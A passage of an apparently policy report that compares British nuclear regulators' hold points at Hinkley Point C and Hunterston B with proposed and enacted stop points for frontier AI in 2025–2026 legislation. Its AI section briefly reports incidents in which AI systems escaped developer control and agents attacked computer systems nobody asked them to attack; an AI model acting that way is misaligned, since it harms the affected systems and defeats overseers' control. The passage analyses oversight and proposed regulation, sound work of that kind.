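| 14 December 2025 | Full power |

The reactor shut down automatically the day after its first chain reaction. EDF stopped it again from June to October 2025 to work on safety valves on the primary circuit. The reactor therefore reached full power fifteen months after its first chain reaction, although EDF had hoped to reach it by the end of 2024.

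ASN did accept one large unfinished item. The steel of the vessel's head contained too much carbon in places, which can make it less resistant to cracking. In 2018 ASN allowed EDF to use the head until the end of 2024. The head can at least be unbolted and replaced, unlike the vessel below it. But ASN later moved the deadline to the first long refuelling shutdown because start-up was delayed, and a British licensee with open points could easily end up asking for a similar extension.

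### How French law differs

In France the government authorises the creation of a reactor by decree, as it did for Flamanville 3 in 2007. The operator then needs the nuclear regulator's authorisation for commissioning, which under French law begins when radioactive material is first used in the installation. Cold and hot tests without fuel come before this, so "commissioning" covers much less than it does in a British licence. The regulator can give a partial authorisation for limited purposes, as ASN did when it let fuel onto the Flamanville site.

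French law requires a stop before fuel loading by default, whereas in Britain the stop exists only if ONR creates one. On a strict reading of LC 21, if ONR had specified nothing, a licensee could load fuel and raise power for test purposes under its own arrangements. ONR is very unlikely to let this happen at a new power station.

The two systems look more alike after fuel loading. The authorisation for Flamanville 3 required EDF to get ASN's agreement before the first chain reaction, before passing 25 per cent of full power and before passing 80 per cent. ONR could set the same stops under LC 21(4). It also has the advantage of being able to set them earlier, for example before the first cold test, without needing a different type of legal power.

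The two regulators also involve the public at different times. ASN consulted on its draft decision for about three weeks in spring 2024, before it authorised fuel loading at Flamanville. ONR published its reasons for the Hinkley Point C vessel consent only after the vessel was in place. ASN's consultation may not have changed much, but consulting before fuel loading gives critics a chance to point out errors while they can still be corrected.

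### Hinkley Point C in late 2026

Hinkley Point C has started commissioning but is still a long way from loading fuel. EDF's central forecast is for unit 1 to operate in 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026).

Preparations for commissioning had begun by November 2020, when inspectors looked at how the commissioning team would hand plant over to the future operators. They found that NNB GenCo had learned from Sizewell B, Flamanville 3 and Taishan in China. ONR's *PO 3* (2020) rated the work green but questioned whether training was keeping pace, and noted that the emergency team would probably need new skills.

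The first readiness inspection went less well. In October 2023, a month before early commissioning was due to start, inspectors rated the arrangements amber and found shortfalls in all five areas they examined, including site safety, handover and the supervision of contractors. ONR (2024) recorded that early commissioning did not start that November, but it is not clear whether the inspection was the reason.

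ONR later gave permission for low-voltage commissioning. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) lists this among the released hold points. ONR wrote the report for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, using information up to May 2025. In 2025 the project completed its first high-voltage tests on the permanent equipment that will connect the station to the grid, according to EDF Energy's *Main Site Forum Feb 2026* (2026).

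Inspectors have since focused on whether the company can manage testing on a larger scale. In May 2024 they had raised an issue about tracing design requirements to the tests meant to prove them. They returned to this issue in November 2025, using the first control cabinets installed and commissioned on the site, and ONR rated the inspection green. In December 2025 ONR reported good progress on the operating rules and instructions the company will need for active commissioning.

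ONR gave two green ratings in 2026 with advice attached. In May inspectors found the governance of commissioning "generally effective", but ONR wanted simpler processes and clearer routes for escalating problems as the number of tests grows. In June they found that the company was controlling design changes during installation and commissioning, though ONR asked for minor improvements in how it manages "commissioning open points". The handling of these points deserves watching because the project has already carried many open points past its construction hold points.

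The safety case again arrives in stages. DESNZ describes the pre-commissioning safety report as the basis for starting commissioning, and says ONR expects it before then. But at Hinkley Point C, low-voltage commissioning began while the report was still to come, and the report's stated purpose was to support active commissioning. Starting without the report is reasonable for switchboards, which pose no radiological hazard, but would be much harder to defend once fuel is involved.

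ONR has left itself a choice about how to control the remaining hold points. Its strategy runs to the start of commercial operation, and in 2016 it said that it would permission activities in stages, through the arrival of fuel to first operation. Its project page also mentions further permissions for key stages of commissioning. But DESNZ describes consents after the one to start construction as optional, so ONR could control some stages with derived powers or flexible permissioning instead.

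| Stage still ahead for unit 1 | Formal power available | Evidence due by then |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and hot functional tests | Consent, LC 21(4) | The six open points on the vessel, before the hot tests |
| First fuel on the site | Consent, LC 4(5) | Arrangements for bringing in and storing nuclear matter |
| Fuel loading | Consent, LC 21(4) | Pre-commissioning safety report and tested emergency arrangements |
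| First chain reaction and increases in power | Consent, LC 21(4) | Reports on the earlier test stages |
| Operation after commissioning | Consent, LC 21(8) | Commissioning report and updated safety case |

ONR does not seem to have used its formal powers for commissioning recently. Licence instrument 529 was the vessel consent of November 2024. Instruments 530 and 531 were the approvals for the company's nuclear safety committee that an inspector recommended in a report dated June 2026. If ONR numbers its instruments in order, it issued none for commissioning in between. The most serious commissioning decisions at Hinkley Point C are therefore still to come, at a time when the company will be under the most pressure to start selling electricity.

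## Delay, refusal and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

A hold point is of little use unless the regulator will keep it closed while the licensee loses money. The construction releases at Hinkley Point C were a mild test of this, because ONR granted each one at about the time NNB GenCo wanted to start work. A reactor that already supplies the grid is a harder test, because it earns nothing while shut down.

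Licence condition 30 (LC 30) creates hold points for such reactors. It requires the licensee to shut a reactor down at regular intervals for inspection and maintenance. Under LC 30(3), ONR can require its consent before the reactor restarts. Under LC 30(2), ONR can agree to let the reactor run past its scheduled shutdown date.

### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

EDF's Hunterston B station in Scotland had two advanced gas-cooled reactors. Each core was a stack of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the fuel and control rods. Radiation slowly shrinks and cracks the bricks. If enough bricks cracked, the channels could distort and stop the control rods from dropping in to shut down the reactor, especially in an earthquake.

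In March 2018 an inspection of reactor 3 showed that more than 350 bricks had cracked. This exceeded the operating allowance in EDF's safety case, although EDF had shown that the core could tolerate 700. EDF had not allowed in its forecasts for cracked bricks causing neighbouring bricks to crack. The reactor stayed shut for 29 months while EDF wrote a new safety case and ONR assessed it.

Before EDF could restart Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, ONR had to agree to the graphite safety case, under a derived power in EDF's LC 22(1) arrangements. ONR also had to give consent under LC 30(3), because the reactor's three-yearly maintenance shutdown had fallen due in the meantime. According to ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 3 Periodic Shutdown 2019* (2020), EDF did the maintenance between February and April 2019, so it was the graphite that kept the reactor shut. Before giving consent, ONR still made extra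 checks on the maintenance and on whether staff were ready to run the reactor after so long.

The new safety case raised the limit from 700 cracked bricks to 1,331. EDF forecast up to 781 cracked bricks after another six months, which would have exceeded the old limit, so the limit may appear to have been raised to fit the forecast. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) gives a technical reason for accepting the change. Most of the cracks would be narrow, and a brick with a single crack less than 6 millimetres wide behaves much like an intact one. Bricks with two or more cracks matter more, but EDF forecast at most 49 of these, against a limit of 300, and ONR's independent advisers made similar predictions.

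ONR did not accept the case as EDF had first written it. EDF had found that an earthquake would rock the core as well as shake it sideways, and that the keys joining the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. An earthquake could therefore crack more bricks just when the control rods had to drop. ONR's graphite inspector wanted stronger evidence that enough margin would remain. EDF developed a new method and estimated that an earthquake could add up to 100 badly cracked bricks, bringing the total to about 150, half the limit. The inspector also had EDF redo its forecasts using a January 2020 inspection of reactor 4.

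The one remaining weakness was that EDF had not shown any margin beyond 1,331 cracked bricks. The inspector thought this number might be the most the core could tolerate, at least on EDF's cautious assumptions.

In August 2020 ONR agreed to about six months' operation, a limit EDF had proposed. EDF then had to inspect the core again and write another safety case. In April 2021 ONR (2021) allowed each reactor to run for a final period of about six months before EDF began removing the fuel. ONR therefore let reactor 3 run for about a year in total after 29 months out of service.

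Reactor 4 had a shorter wait after EDF shut it down for inspection in October 2018, when its cracking was still within the allowance. In August 2019, ONR let it restart and run for about four months, according to Dalton's *Hunterston Graphite Cracks / UK’s Regulator Says Reactor B-2 Can Restart* (2019).

### A postponed shutdown at Hinkley Point B

Hinkley Point B, EDF's older station beside Hinkley Point C, had reactors of the same design as Hunterston's. In May 2021 ONR agreed under LC 30(2) to postpone the maintenance shutdown of Hinkley Point B's reactor 4 by a year. The reactor was near the end of its life, and EDF wanted to run it for two more periods, of about seven and five months.

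EDF had a good argument for the extension. By the new date the reactor would have spent at most 1,011 days at power since its last maintenance shutdown, fewer than the 1,095 days in a normal three-year interval, according to ONR's *Extension to Hinkley Point B Reactor 4 Operating Period* (2021). ONR's risk specialist calculated that a four-year interval would raise one measure of accident frequency by 1.5 per cent. Inspectors in four other disciplines assessed the case. The graphite specialist saw no need for a full assessment, because EDF still had to inspect the core about every six months.

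The mechanical engineering inspector asked for two follow-up actions, one on how a station panel had made its decisions and the other on inspecting the bolts that held certain motors. ONR tracked both but did not require them to be completed before it gave its agreement.

ONR's caution was proportionate to the problem at each station. At Hunterston, EDF had to explain damage it had failed to predict, whereas at Hinkley Point B it had to show that another year of operation would change very little. In both cases the reactor could not run without ONR's approval. ONR accepted EDF's report on Hinkley Point B only 11 days before the reactor would have had to shut down.

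### Why ONR rarely needs to refuse

ONR did not formally refuse EDF at Hunterston, and it granted every construction permission at Hinkley Point C from the first concrete to the first reactor vessel. A critic could conclude that ONR always grants permission eventually.

Counting refusals cannot settle this, because licensees seldom submit requests they expect ONR to reject. Inspectors raise objections in early meetings and the licensee's own committees send weak work back, so most of the argument takes place before the formal request. For the nuclear island at Hinkley Point C, ONR had drafted its report before NNB GenCo applied.

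Refusals would also be rare if ONR were too lenient, or if licensees were so anxious to please it that they over-engineered everything. What changed before each release is more informative. At Hunterston, EDF had to produce a new earthquake analysis. At Hinkley Point C, three groups of inspectors rejected the first justification for the underground galleries, and NNB GenCo had to supply more evidence. ONR also held back the Sizewell C licence in 2022, the closest of these cases to a refusal.

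This suggests that the stops are binding. ONR has been flexible about when some evidence arrives, as with the items left open at the vessel's release, but its specialists supported these releases by the time ONR granted them.

### How much delay a hold point adds

An assessment delays the work only if the licensee is ready to start before ONR has finished:

added delay = max(0, assessment time − time between submission and readiness to start)

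EDF submitted the safety case for Hunterston's reactor 3 on 17 June 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF Energy gets go-ahead to restart Hunterston B Reactor 4*. The main maintenance was already complete, so the reactor was otherwise more or less ready to restart. ONR's assessment took just over 14 months and delayed the restart by about that long.

A faster regulator could not have saved all of that time. EDF spent part of it updating its forecasts, developing the earthquake method and inspecting ten more fuel channels, and its own operating limits would have required much of that work anyway. The first 15 months of the shutdown passed before EDF submitted the case.

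In new construction, a licensee that allows the three months ONR usually advises, and gets an answer within that time, loses nothing. Early submission therefore matters a great deal, and a late discovery like the cracks at Hunterston is expensive.

The formula leaves out the extra work that licensees do because they expect ONR to object, which can be an important source of delay. If a licensee spends an extra year strengthening a design for this reason, then submits in good time and gets its consent on schedule, the formula gives a delay of zero, although the prospect of the hold point has lengthened the project by a year. Most of the reformers' complaints are about this kind of extra work.

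### Delay from other causes

Hinkley Point C is years late, but its hold points explain little of the delay. In 2022, EDF expected to finish in 2027. By the time Sizewell C received its licence in 2024, the date had moved to between 2029 and 2031 and the estimated cost was £43 billion in current prices, according to the energy news site Current±.

EDF's own complaints about regulation concentrated on fish protection. In Buckland's *Enabling clean energy through smarter, proportionate nuclear regulation* (2025), the company blamed environmental rules for "six years of regulatory delays" over a device to scare fish away from the cooling-water intakes. It put the cost of the station's fish protection at more than £700 million. The six years refer to the length of the dispute, and EDF did not say that the dispute would delay the station's opening by six years. EDF praised ONR's goal-setting approach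 in the same article, but it still needs ONR's permission and so has reason not to criticise the regulator.

The dispute may have produced another stop, which would work much like a hold point except that ONR could not release it. In June 2026 *The Times* reported that Natural England, the government's nature adviser, wanted EDF to create salt marshes before the station could generate power. EDF told residents that it could not start generating without doing more for fish, according to nuclear-news' repost of the report, *Hinkley Nuclear plant could be delayed again by demands to protect fish* (2026). Natural England replied that the original planning consent required EDF to mitigate the harm fully.

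Design changes, faulty work and finance cause delays of their own, which a hold point can make more visible. At Flamanville 3, for example, poor welds needed repair, and the French regulator decided only that EDF must repair them before start-up. Counting the whole repair as regulatory delay would blame the regulator for the poor welding. Finance can stop a project much earlier, before it has a licence or any hold points.

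### The reformers' case

In 2025 the government appointed John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Its final report, Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), came out in November with 47 recommendations. It called for a "radical reset" and blamed regulators, government and industry for making Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

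The Taskforce found that licensees rarely challenge ONR because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. One licensee rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked it. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months.

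Inspectors can also ask for too much. During the design assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some ONR inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative involved a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the vendor had spent considerable time and money on the dispute.

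The Taskforce's best example is a radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts a year to a member of the public. Under ONR's principles, inspectors need not press for improvements below that dose, but licensees often treat it as a standard to meet. The figure comes from treating a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as tolerable and applying the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts gives one in a million. But the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, and a transatlantic flight adds 0.08.

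These examples are persuasive, but they are hard to check because the Taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies. In its evidence to the Taskforce, ONR cited a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of stakeholders agreed that ONR acted proportionately. The survey had only 150 responses, and a licensee that has over-engineered its plant to avoid an argument with ONR may have no complaint about it.

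The Taskforce's main proposal on permissioning was a five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation, chaired by the chief nuclear inspector. It would have the final say on major regulatory decisions, work to clear time limits and be able to direct regulators on how to handle an application. ONR would still make day-to-day decisions about existing plants, probably including most restart consents under LC 30(3). A disputed consent for a new station could go to the Commission.

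The Taskforce also wanted ONR to appoint someone from outside the team to challenge excessive caution on important projects. This would be a useful addition to the enhanced decision-making process, whose consultees can block a decision.

The think tank Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* went further, proposing a tribunal that would use cost-benefit analysis to settle disputes between ONR and builders within weeks. Such a deadline would have suited the fuel pool dispute better than the Hunterston one, where important new evidence emerged seven months after EDF submitted its case.

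### What the government and ONR have changed

The government accepted the recommendations in principle and published its plan in March 2026, promising to finish by the end of 2027 if Parliament has time. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) does not propose to abolish hold points. Several of its reforms could still affect what happens at one:

| Subject | Government's plan | Possible effect at a hold point |
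|---|---|---|
| Commission | A new body to settle issues on which regulators cannot agree | A final decision when regulators disagree about a release |
| Lead regulator | ONR as the single point of contact from March 2026 | Fewer conflicting demands |
| Safety cases | Shorter documents that licensees write for their own use | Less material for ONR to assess |
| Tolerable risk | An expert panel's report by June 2026 and new regulatory guidance by December | Inspectors may stop pressing for improvements sooner |
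| Proportionality | A legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" | Licensees may reject more safety measures on cost |
| Conventional hazards | No nuclear licence conditions where they are irrelevant | Less ONR control over ordinary building work |

The changes to risk and proportionality could matter most, because they affect which safety cases ONR accepts. The Taskforce wanted to drop "grossly" from the ALARP test, which might let a licensee refuse a safety measure that costs only slightly more than its benefit. The government has promised only to define "grossly disproportionate", so the effect depends on the definition it chooses.

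The government's version of the Commission also seems narrower than the Taskforce's. As a body that settles disagreements between regulators, it might never consider a consent that involved only ONR and a licensee. 39 Essex Chambers thought it unclear how much of ONR's work the Commission would take over.

The government expects the reforms to avoid months of delay and hundreds of millions of pounds in extra costs at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. It attributes these savings to better coordination, repeated designs and environmental permitting, and does not mention hold points. A saving of £900 million, at the upper end of that range, would be about 2 per cent of the cost of Hinkley Point C alone.

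Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, also wrote to regulators and the industry asking for "clear timelines" for decisions, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. ONR replied in September 2026 that it had set up a group to coordinate regulators and a forum for chief executives, and had published new guidance on safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It supported the Commission and was reviewing its own processes to find decisions it could streamline. That review is the part of the reply most likely to affect permissioning, but ONR did not name any hold points it would remove.

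ONR had already begun to use lighter methods under its existing powers. The clearest example is the flexible permission for the second reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C. In its 2024/25 annual report, ONR also mentioned "innovative permissioning" that had shortened the docking of submarines. It has also promoted regulatory sandboxes, in which licensees can test new ideas with inspectors outside the formal permissioning process, as ONR (2025) explained in a letter that September.

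The reforms so far are not a radical reset, as 39 Essex Chambers pointed out in August 2026. The 36 standard licence conditions remain, and ONR did not expect to publish its revised safety assessment principles until December.

### The case for keeping the present thresholds

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defended existing safety standards against pressure to build reactors faster, much of which they attributed to AI companies that wanted electricity for data centres. They objected to discarding the linear no-threshold model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the international counterpart of ALARP, without a well-tested replacement. They also warned that political pressure would distort the weighing of costs and benefits, and that an accident could destroy public trust in nuclear power.

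They aimed much of this at the United States, where a presidential order in May 2025 had called for reform of the nuclear regulator. They noted that the British review was unfinished. The British plan that followed avoids their first objection because it keeps both the linear model and the legal dose limits. It would change how ONR applies both at doses far below the limits.

The reformers have the better argument on that narrower question, although the government overstates it. In its plan, the government complains of safety upgrades with "no health benefits", but under the model it is keeping, any reduction in dose brings some benefit. It could more sensibly claim that the benefit is too small to justify the cost.

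The objection about political pressure is harder to answer. Guerra and Khlaaf drew on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who argued that the risk a society will accept depends on public attitudes as well as science. The Taskforce also treated tolerable risk as a judgement about what society values, and concluded that ministers should make it instead of ONR. But ministers also want more reactors. The government gave the question to an independent panel but said it would take further action if the result did not achieve what the recommendation intended, which limits the panel's independence.

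The plan would also give ONR a new legal objective, which the government describes in two ways. In one passage, ONR could consider national security, climate and economic growth. In another, it would have an objective to "further the delivery" of the government's goals in those areas. The second is much stronger, and could make it harder for ONR to keep a reactor like Hunterston's shut for 29 months. The wording of the legislation will therefore matter more than most of the organisational changes.

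### Sizewell C

Sizewell C could take many of its permissions under the reformed system. Current± reported that ONR's next step after licensing the station in May 2024 was to use its licence powers to require Sizewell C Ltd to request permission to start nuclear-related construction. The company will also need permission for later key stages of construction and commissioning, up to the start of commercial operation and beyond. ONR is therefore staging the project much as it did Hinkley Point C.

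Each permission for Sizewell C may require less assessment, because the plant largely repeats the Hinkley Point C design and ONR can concentrate on what has changed, as it did for the second reactor vessel. This should help most with the equipment inside the buildings and least with the foundations, which depend on the ground in Suffolk. ONR will also have to judge a different licensee and how well it controls its contractors. Weaknesses in that control led to the faulty concrete at Hinkley Point C, and copying the design will not prevent them.

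## Proposed and actual stop points for AI, 2023 to December 2026

No law in the European Union, California or New York lets a regulator make a company wait for permission before it trains or releases a general-purpose AI model, as ONR can for stages of nuclear construction and commissioning. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed such a power since 2023, mostly for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time.

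A stop point for AI is a stage of training or deployment that a developer may not begin until it has met some condition. The condition can be as weak as the developer's own approval or a two-week wait. A stop point resembles one of ONR's hold points only if an outside authority has to release it.

Much AI legislation creates reporting duties or powers to stop work rather than consent requirements. A reporting duty makes the developer tell the government or the public about its model, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply. A power to stop lets an authority halt work that would otherwise continue, as ONR can under LC 19(5). A consent requirement, like those ONR creates under LC 19(4), forbids the work until the authority agrees. The difference matters most when the authority is slow or unsure, because only a consent requirement prevents the work while the authority decides.

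### Licensing proposals, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the US government should consider licensing the most powerful models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Smith (2024) identified three stages at which licences could apply. A developer first needs a data centre with thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model, which starts as random numbers and improves as the developer runs huge amounts of data through it. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either as a service or by publishing it for anyone to download.

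Each stage could have its own licence. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, would need one for its data centres. OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model in an approved data centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. To get both, it would have to run verified tests of the model's abilities at intervals during training and before release, and show that the model behaved safely.

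Smith also considered a single licence for deployment, with conditions on how the developer had trained the model. This would be simpler, but a foreign government could steal a model from a badly protected data centre before the developer applied for the licence. ONR sets hold points early in construction for a similar reason.

Even leading developers were discovering new abilities and safety problems in their models after releasing them, so a regulator might have lacked reliable evidence for deciding when to lift a stop. Smith took this as a reason to invest in better tests and to keep monitoring models after release.

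The campaign group ControlAI proposed a similar set of licences in *A Narrow Path* (2024), one each for large data centres, training above a set amount of computation, and new applications that would greatly extend a licensed model's abilities. The last is a useful addition because a company can make a finished model much more capable without training a new one.

Governments did much less. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report very large training runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. Even under that bill, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued afterwards.

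In July 2025 the researcher Haydn Belfield suggested introducing regulatory consent for large AI training runs in steps. Regulators could first require advance notice of the runs, then risk assessments, and eventually approve each run before it started. He also proposed reports on data centre use and a separate gate at release. A regulator would then see many ordinary training runs before it had to rule on one, much as ONR held a practice assessment before its first consent at Hinkley Point C.

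### What the law requires

Among developers of general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission may receive the notice during training, but the developer can continue without waiting for a reply.

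Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can respond by offering to reduce the risk. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer binding and close the matter.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities and the results of its risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. It can publish the report and release the model on the same day. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

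New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a final version that is much closer to California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

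| Law | Reporting duty | Power to stop a model | Consent before training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, the Commission can seek its restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No specific power, only penalties | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, to the public and the state | No specific power, only penalties | No |

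### The White House Accord of September 2026

Pressure for something stronger grew in the summer of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. In the worst of them, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, limits on the pace of development agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt at a global agreement. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

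In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding rules. It said that the government should set the safety standards and that models should be independently examined before both external and internal deployment. Internal deployment means that a company uses a model for its own work, which can include building the next model. A stop that applies only at public release would come too late to control this use.

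On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies instead signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

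The Accord has had some practical effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House later gave the companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor under a voluntary agreement has no legal power to hold a model back. The nearest equivalent at Hinkley Point C would be NNB GenCo's internal reviewers without ONR's backing.

### The FRONTIER Act

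The FRONTIER Act was then the main AI safety bill in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four other members on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement would mainly list names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer would have to file it and pay a fee but, unlike with a licence, nobody would have to approve it. The developer would also have to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, much as in California.

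The bill's real stop is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious harmful conduct by the model without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

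A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $10,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement.

This is much closer to an ONR direction than to a consent, but the government would bear the burden of proof instead of the company. The developer could resume work if the government failed to keep proving the danger.

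The bill would also make the biggest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

That test is looser than ALARP. ALARP would require a developer to adopt a safeguard that cost $1 million and prevented $10 million of expected harm. Under the bill's definition, a model whose total benefits already exceeded its risk would pass without that safeguard, although the Commerce Department could set other minimum requirements.

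### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It used similar thresholds for damage and casualties, and required the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

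The largest difference was that the Commerce Department could not block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. As Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, the users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of issuing no order.

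The draft would also have barred the states and any other federal agency from suspending a model on these grounds. Its evaluators would not have needed a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim wrote that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. He also thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on those in the FRONTIER Act. But the court route puts almost all the risk of uncertainty on the public, because a dangerous model stays in use when the evidence about it is incomplete, as it often will be.

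Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Bills that would go further

By early December Congress had stronger proposals to consider. On 19 November three representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

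Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the main federal bills that would clearly require a developer to get consent before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have some informal say over releases. If so, a company might hesitate to release a model against their wishes, but it would have no statutory test to meet and no written reasons to challenge.

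Both bills and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on frontier safety. None of the three bills had become law by early December, and any still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse unless reintroduced.

A rule can also require a test before release without giving the tester any control over the release. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate each model before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed regulator would let models through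 by default.

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave five principles:

- risk assessments by the developer;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement";
- pacing the frontier of AI.

The risk assessments would happen each time a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally, earlier than the reports California requires. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees and could check whether a company's safety practices worked as the company described.

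The government could also block the release, internal use or training of a model that presented an "unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined administrative process. This power is much wider than the one in Anthropic's October draft, which required an imminent catastrophe and the involvement of a court. Amodei also now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could go further in most areas. He was outlining principles, though, and much would depend on how a bill defined "unacceptable".

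Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum, from ordinary help with writing code to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants to prevent the extreme version with a waiting period required by law, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait by much longer.

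Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It describes this as an experiment.

The company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay was due to run from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

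The stops proposed or adopted that autumn differ most in who can end them:

| Stop | Status in early December 2026 | Who can release it | On what evidence |
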